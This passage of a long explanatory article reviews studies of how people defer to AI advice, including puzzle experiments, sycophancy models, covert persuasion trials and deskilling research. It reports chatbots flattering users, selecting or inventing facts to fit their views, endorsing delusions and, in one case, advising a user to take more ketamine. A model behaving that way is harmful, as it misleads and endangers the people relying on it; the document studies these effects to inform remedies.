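Suppose a participant reasonably expects the chatbot to be right 95% of the time and knows that their own answers to such puzzles are right 46% of the time. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds that it is the chatbot are 0.95 × 0.54 to 0.05 × 0.46, or about 22 to 1, so the participant should follow the chatbot. In the first two experiments, a wrong answer also carried no penalty, so by the usual calculation few checks were worth the effort.

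One objection is that checking these answers takes only a few seconds, so a participant who cared at all about being right could easily have done so. For example, if the pen costs 20 cents, the notebook costs $2.20 and the two together cost $2.40, which doesn't match the total in the puzzle. But this objection applies only to people who know how to check. Someone who finds the puzzle confusing may learn little from looking at it again.

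Surrender is harder to defend once people have evidence against the chatbot. A participant in the third experiment might begin 90% sure that the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and allow a 10% chance that it is right only half the time. If feedback then shows that two of its first three answers were wrong, Bayes' rule raises that 10% to about 85%. People with pay and feedback got 64% of the puzzles right on their own, so from then on this participant should usually prefer their own answer. Yet when people in that group consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it nearly 58% of the time. That average includes the early puzzles, when they had little reason to distrust the chatbot, so it doesn't show how many people kept deferring once they had good reason to distrust it.

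The harm from deference also depends on how often the assistant errs. With the accuracy rates from the first experiment, the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get 69% of the puzzles right instead of 46%. But they might check even less, because they would rarely catch a mistake.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

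People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get almost all the questions wrong.

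In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with saved wrong answers. The gap grew, with people declining 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded them of these stakes at every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

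| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

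Only the second experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it, although their answers were much worse with AI.

This was expensive for people who played for money. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost six cents per question.

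Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. In the third, stakes raised the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the increase was larger with AI, where the rate rose from 2% to 8%. But even with stakes, people with AI declined far less often than people without AI who had nothing at stake.

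Having money at stake also made people consult the AI less. In the third experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't.

### Should they have expected bad advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But as with the pedestrian hit by the aeroplane door, whether a choice was sensible depends on what the person had reason to believe, not on how it turned out.

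The participants never saw the model's name, and nobody told them whether its answers were right. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three missed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right, so someone used to assistants like these had good reason to expect decent advice. Under the payment rule, it pays to answer whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so a person who was 76% confident because an AI had given an answer was right to answer, given that confidence.

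People without AI may also have declined so often simply because they had nothing to write. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining, and a person who has no idea what colour the turtle in a cartoon is can't write much else. Once an answer is on the screen, writing something takes little effort. Some of the drop in declining may reflect how easy it was to answer rather than a change in how much people thought they needed to know.

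People with AI answered more questions but gave fewer right answers, which is harder to excuse because some must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out. Someone who clearly remembers the uniform has strong evidence of their own and should often keep their answer even if the AI is usually reliable. In the third and fourth experiments, stakes raised the share of right answers among people with AI but not among people without it. The advice was the same, so people with AI could apparently have done better without stakes too. They may have drawn on their own memories or looked the answer up elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record.

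Nobody has yet run this experiment with an AI that is usually right. If people declined to answer just as rarely with such an AI, that would often be rational, because they would have an answer worth giving. It would be more worrying if they declined just as rarely after learning that the AI was inaccurate.

### What helps people tell good advice from bad?

A remedy can make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a warning makes users reject 30% of its answers at random. In every 100 answers, they will reject one or two wrong ones and 28 or 29 right ones. Most users would have been better off without the warning. A remedy improves people's ability to spot errors only if it makes them reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, as pay and feedback did in the puzzle experiment.

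Few interventions reliably make people's reliance on AI more appropriate. Of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven did, five made it less appropriate and six had no clear effect. Hardly any of the participants were experts in the subject or in AI. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add that most experiments measure only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it.

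General warnings are the easiest remedy for a company to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for them weak and mixed. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its advice on diagnoses no differently from students who saw no notice. In another, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but the AI's specific false claims still influenced them. This is unsurprising, because a notice that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong.

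Explanations can do harm, because they sometimes make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers when they had links to sources, which do make checking easier, or when the answers contained visible inconsistencies. In the reanalysis of the law school questions, explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

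Telling people where an AI fails seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which short descriptions of the AI's typical mistakes helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Ben, for example, might be told that the AI is often wrong about small towns. He would then keep his own answers where they are better and follow the AI elsewhere. There is still little evidence for this approach, and someone has to find the pattern in the mistakes before describing it.

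Even one overall accuracy figure may help a little. In the hotel review experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw coloured highlights on the words that influenced it. The reliance loss was similar in both groups. People can compare the accuracy figure with how sure they are in each case, and override the AI only when they are very sure, even though the figure doesn't show which answers are wrong.

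An AI can do this more precisely if it shows how uncertain it is about each answer. That should help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. Otherwise, it only serves as another general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which researchers matched a language model's explanations to its internal confidence. Users' confidence then came closer to the model's accuracy.

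An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right, and it declines 20, of which 15 would have been wrong. It then gets 75 of the remaining 80 right, or about 94%. Users who follow every answer it gives will accept 5 wrong answers instead of 20, without having become any better at judging its answers. They still have to deal with the 20 declined questions themselves.

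Having an AI sometimes withhold advice works only if people still listen when it does give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and it gave no advice on two of the decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

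Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, the rate rose from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Confident people may find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own opinion, and the researchers found some support for this explanation.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the AI's advice was never wrong and the researchers chose at random when it would be silent. Each decision also had two equally good options, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so some people who switched gained nothing. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the confident group also switched more often when switching would improve their decision.

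Reasoning models often show users their chain of thought or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages people to defer to the model for bad reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look like a thinker to whom a person could hand over a judgement. People then defer if they also believe it is better informed or more intelligent than they are. Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers.

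They offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result, and the case for hiding all reasons seems weak, because a user can check the steps of even an unfaithful chain of thought. If the chatbot writes that $2.20 minus $2 is 20 cents, so the pen costs 20 cents, a careful reader can see that the notebook would then cost only $1.80 more than the pen. But few people may read that carefully. Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot gave a short rationale with every wrong answer, and people who consulted it in the first experiment still followed it four times out of five.

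## Can a perfectly rational user be misled by an agreeable chatbot?

Many of the people who copied a faulty chatbot's answers to short puzzles could have caught the mistakes with a little arithmetic, but careless thinking may not explain more serious false beliefs. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

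Many people blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users things that agree with their views, for misleading users. Training encourages it because people often give agreeable answers high ratings. In two models published in February 2026, a user who is never careless and always revises credences by Bayes' rule can still become nearly certain of something false when the chatbot is sycophantic.

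### A conversation in four steps

Chandra and colleagues model a conversation about one yes-or-no claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. The claim is true, and the user starts with a credence of 0.5 in it. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their credences. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
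2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the claim, such as two news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced, and it can be an invention.
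4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A number π, between 0 and 1, sets how often the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. When it is sycophantic, the chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last rather than pushing a particular view. A conversation runs for 100 rounds, and it counts as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood.

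Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user spirals into confidence in the falsehood only after receiving 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. The rate of spirals was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. Then the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the user is as likely to end up confident of the falsehood as of the truth.

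False statements alone don't explain the result. In another simulation, the chatbot invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level, because its inventions didn't build on what the user had just said.

Whether this user is perfectly rational depends on the kind of rationality. They are structurally rational, because their credences are coherent and they update correctly. But they are wrong about where the facts come from, so applying Bayes' rule leads them to mistaken conclusions, as it did the doctor who overrated a drug test. If they have read that chatbots flatter people and still treat this one as impartial, they are ignoring evidence and so are not substantively rational.

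### How true statements can mislead

To test whether stopping chatbots from making things up would prevent spirals, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that reports only true facts but picks the one that best fits the user's view. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

In an example with the same probabilities, Priya suspects that a certain model of used car is unreliable, but it is actually reliable. Owners of a reliable model write a good review 60% of the time, and owners of an unreliable one 40% of the time. Priya starts out 50% sure that the model is unreliable and keeps telling a chatbot about her suspicion. In each of ten rounds, the chatbot reads two new reviews and quotes a bad one if it finds one, and a good one otherwise. It quotes six bad reviews and four good ones, about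 as expected, and all ten are genuine.

If Priya assumes that the chatbot picks reviews at random, each bad review multiplies the odds that the car is unreliable by 1.5, and each good one divides them by 1.5. The odds end up at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so she is 69% confident that the car is unreliable when it is in fact reliable.

To correct for the selection, she has to work out how likely the chatbot was to quote a bad review if the car is reliable and if it isn't. With a reliable car, both reviews are good 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the chatbot quotes a bad one the other 64% of the time. With an unreliable car, it quotes a bad one 84% of the time. A bad review is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a good one is stronger, because the chatbot quotes a good review only when both are good.

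| How the chatbot picks a review | Quotes a bad one if the car is unreliable | Quotes a bad one if the car is reliable | A bad review multiplies the odds by | A good review divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A bad one, if either of two is bad | 84% | 64% | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| A bad one, if any of ten is bad | 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.006 | 58 |

If Priya uses the second row, the same six bad reviews and four good ones bring the odds that the car is unreliable down to about 1 to 5. She is now 83% confident, correctly, that it is reliable. But to work this out, she had to know which way the chatbot leaned, how consistently it did so and how many reviews it had read. The number of reviews matters a great deal, because a bad review tells her almost nothing if the chatbot searched ten to find it. Chatbots rarely mention how much they left out.

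In the full model, the user's opinion changes during the conversation, and the chatbot's selection of facts changes with it. When the user's credence in the truth is 50%, a truthful chatbot that always agrees reports a fact in favour of the truth 60% of the time, just as an impartial one does. Once that credence falls below about 29%, most of the agreeable chatbot's reports favour the falsehood. An early run of misleading reports can therefore sustain itself. If conversations never ended, about 15% of users would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood.

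### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this chatbot replies sycophantically (π). The user starts by considering every value of π equally likely, then updates their beliefs about both the claim and π after each reply.

Informed users had far fewer spirals than naive ones. But when the chatbot could invent facts, their rate stayed significantly above the rate with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined at values of 0.6 and above, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A chatbot that only selected true facts was more effective at misleading informed users than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically.

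A chatbot may agree with a user because the user is right or because it is flattering them. Knowing that flattery is possible isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct in a particular case.

Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor orders a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works but still convicts all 60 incriminated defendants, because each is 50% likely to be guilty.

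However, the judge is not deceived, because half of those 60 defendants are guilty, as the judge believes. Something similar limits the danger to the informed user. If they start at 50% confidence and their model of the chatbot is correct, Bayes' rule guarantees that they will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Anyone willing to act at 99% confidence has to accept a risk of about that size.

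So a user who is both rational and well informed is fairly safe, and the alarming rates occur among users who misjudge the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues would reply that even small rates matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who is trying to discover a pattern. The user sees some initial data, picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example generated by the true pattern, but the sycophantic one replies with an example generated as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats this example as independent evidence and updates their beliefs.

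When a chatbot chooses examples to fit what each user already believes, users' credences provably stay the same on average. Suppose 100 users are each 60% confident of hypothesis A and 40% confident of hypothesis B. After long conversations, about 60 of them will be nearly certain of A and about 40 nearly certain of B, whichever hypothesis is true. As a group they have learned nothing, but each user feels that the evidence has settled the matter. The proof doesn't assume that users prefer to hear agreement, only that they are wrong about how the chatbot chooses its examples.

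Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 asked each person to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another set of numbers, and how it chose the set depended on which group they were in.

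| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

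Someone who guesses "up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has seen a true example of the rule. The example fits both their guess and the right answer, but they become more confident in their guess anyway. A random example such as 14, 2, 90 would have refuted it. The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted it in advance. The much larger difference between random examples and the ordinary chatbot came from an exploratory comparison. About 16% of the people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. These missing ratings may have affected the average confidence ratings.

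Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have interpreted a stated guess as a request to verify it, rather than flattering the user, though the effect on the user is the same.

### Do real users behave like this?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss politics with chatbots in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions, while a control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics. Short conversations with validating chatbots made people's attitudes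 more extreme and more certain, and conversations with challenging ones did the opposite.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave people facts on one side of the issue, and others only agreed or disagreed with people's views. One-sided facts mainly explained why attitudes became more extreme, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. The models predict this, since a Bayesian updates on selected evidence but not on validation. People also resembled the naive user more than the informed one, because they considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

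These effects came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the same experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 did not strengthen their views even when instructed to, though it could weaken them for up to 21 days. People may already know the best arguments for their own side, and hearing them again gives a Bayesian no reason to become more confident.

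Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most serious challenge to the idea that sycophancy usually pushes people further towards what they already think. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

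Conlon and Schwardmann think that users extract the information in the advice and, on average, allow for its slant. This is compatible with the models. In the calculation above, a user at 50% hears facts in favour of the truth more often than not, even from a chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact. Most such users end up right. An average over many short conversations would mostly reflect that learning, whereas a spiral affects a minority of users over a long conversation.

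Experiments have also tested versions of the two remedies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were uncertain about. Chatbots free to lie were about as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories. This fits the prediction that truthfulness helps, although these chatbots argued for a fixed view instead of agreeing with the user.

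Warnings worked less well on people than on the informed Bayesian. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict. In a later study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective than people who saw no warning, but they were about as sure of being in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

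An ideal reasoner would have given the chatbot's verdict very little weight, because the chatbot had no information except what the user had told it. People apparently believed the warning about the chatbot but did not apply it to their own case.

### A hundred rounds on one subject

Both models assume that the user keeps discussing one question with the chatbot and has no other source of information about it. Ordinary use is far from this, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the assistant given to one group covertly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

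This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The shift on that question could have been due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features to the platform to prompt more talk about the economy. When it did come up, the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to add much, either. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments heard more than twice as many of them as people with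 the fewest openings, but changed their minds no more, whereas in the Bayesian models every new fact affects the user's beliefs.

The assistant in this experiment argued against people's views instead of agreeing with them, so the experiment doesn't test sycophancy. Agreement is also much easier to deliver, because a sycophantic chatbot can respond to whatever the user brings up, while a covert persuader has to wait for a chance to make its case. The experiment still suggests that most users don't return to one subject often enough to spiral, whatever the chatbot does.

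The people who spiral are unusual in this respect, so we can learn little about them from an average over thousands of ordinary users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted these logs better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. But the logs lack a comparison group of people who had similar ideas and a less agreeable chatbot, so they can't show how many would have become deluded anyway. They also don't show how common spirals are among all users.

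The user's initial confidence also matters. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, someone who began 99.9% sure of the truth would need 29 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% confident in the falsehood, compared with 12 for someone who began at 50%. Few people start out 50% confident that they live in a false universe, so something other than one-sided facts may have first moved people like Torres, such as distress, drugs or the chatbot's warmth.

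None of the studies described here randomly assigned everyday users to a more or less sycophantic assistant for months and tracked their beliefs on subjects they cared about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closest. In it, 1,364 people discussed personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family, largely because they felt the AI understood them, not because it made them more certain. Neither Bayesian model includes this feeling of being understood, which could help explain why some users keep returning to the same conversation.

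## What does lasting reliance on AI do to a person's own reasoning?

People deciding whether to accept an AI's answer usually consider only that answer. But they keep their ability to spot bad answers partly by working out answers themselves. Someone who defers to AI many times, with good reason each time, might therefore become unable to tell when deferring is a mistake.

### How sensible deference could undermine itself

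The argument has four premises:

1. To judge whether an AI answer is right, people often need some of the skill it would take to produce it.
2. People acquire and keep that skill through practice.
3. Someone who lets an AI system do the work gets less practice.
4. On each occasion, the practice they miss is worth less than the time they save.

Suppose a bookkeeper can let an AI system prepare each client's accounts, which saves work worth 3 units. The system makes a mistake in 5% of accounts, each mistake causes a loss of 100 units, and the bookkeeper catches 80% of mistakes by checking. Checking a set of accounts then prevents an average loss of 4 units and takes effort worth 2. Suppose also that the share they catch falls by 0.1 percentage points with each set they leave to the AI. After 500 sets they catch only 30%, so a check prevents an average loss of 1.5 units, which is less than the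 effort it takes.

The fourth premise is false at first in this example, although it looks true. A drop of a tenth of a point means a loss of 0.005 on each later set of accounts. If the bookkeeper still has 1,000 sets to check, the losses add up to 5, which is more than the 3 they save. They should therefore prepare some accounts themselves, at least until fewer than 600 remain. The first decisions to delegate weren't really rational, because they left out these small later losses. The premise can still be true for the bookkeeper if somebody else, such as a future client, bears the losses.

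The first premise has exceptions too. People who can't forecast the weather can still judge a weather app by its record, and a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. But many AI answers have neither a track record nor an automatic check. Wharton's Hamsa Bastani, who studies AI and learning, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch may not build the skills they need to use them well.

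The second and third premises are largely empirical. A person who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, never acquired it, or sensibly put their effort into something else.

### Do experienced people lose skills?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI system marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the system was on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

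Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient hardly changed.

Other figures from the same centres make the fall harder to interpret. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Yet in randomised trials, AI typically raises detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become less attentive even with AI, or something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and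 they could take more patients from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload could also have affected detection.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

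| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with fewer | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate was clearly different before and after the period of AI use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

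A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they never relied on AI, since they found no more polyps with it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. But Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A recent review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

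Spotting a polyp also depends mostly on visual attention. Even if doctors lose some of that, an accountant who delegates work to AI for years won't necessarily lose the ability to follow an argument.

### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Teachers reviewed a topic, students practised it, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest used a version supplied with the teachers' solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

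Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 42% on the practice problems, against 28% for those without AI. In the exam, they scored about 27%, against 32% for those who had practised without AI. Students with the hint-giving version scored 65% in practice and about the same in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Students had mostly used the ordinary chatbot to avoid working through the problems. It answered only about half of them correctly, but Bastani and colleagues conclude that its mistakes weren't the main reason for the lower exam scores.

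The students didn't notice how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. This matters for the bookkeeper, who can allow for the harm from missed practice only if they know about it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect after about ten minutes. Adults worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, the solve rate on these three problems was 17 percentage points lower among those who had used AI than among people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems,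 and AI had helped weak solvers avoid exclusion. When they corrected this in a second experiment, the difference shrank to six points.

People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the gap presumably reflects missed practice and lower motivation. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. Participants lost no money by skipping, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

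In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant. They weren't significantly faster than the others, and they scored lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking about the code, for instance by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three.

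AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates read about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use ordinary chatbots did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and about three quarters of their advantage remained a week later.

| Unaided test | Earlier work with AI | Earlier work without AI |
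|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 27% | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | 32% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 50% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 63% | 56% |

The difference may lie in which work people handed to the AI. In the Turkish school, the exam tested the same skill that students used to solve the practice problems. The undergraduates' first test covered facts and concepts, and those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Some of them did have the chatbot draft the essay, but the resulting gain in quality was gone a week later.

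How people use AI therefore seems to matter a great deal, but in most of these comparisons people chose for themselves how to use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. The people who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey is better evidence because researchers chose at random which classes got it.

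Few experiments last longer than a week. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that did, a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, however, it was mainly the senior lawyers who had benefited, and juniors who had used AI were on average no better or worse than juniors who had not. The juniors' improved drafts were therefore a poor guide to what they had learned.

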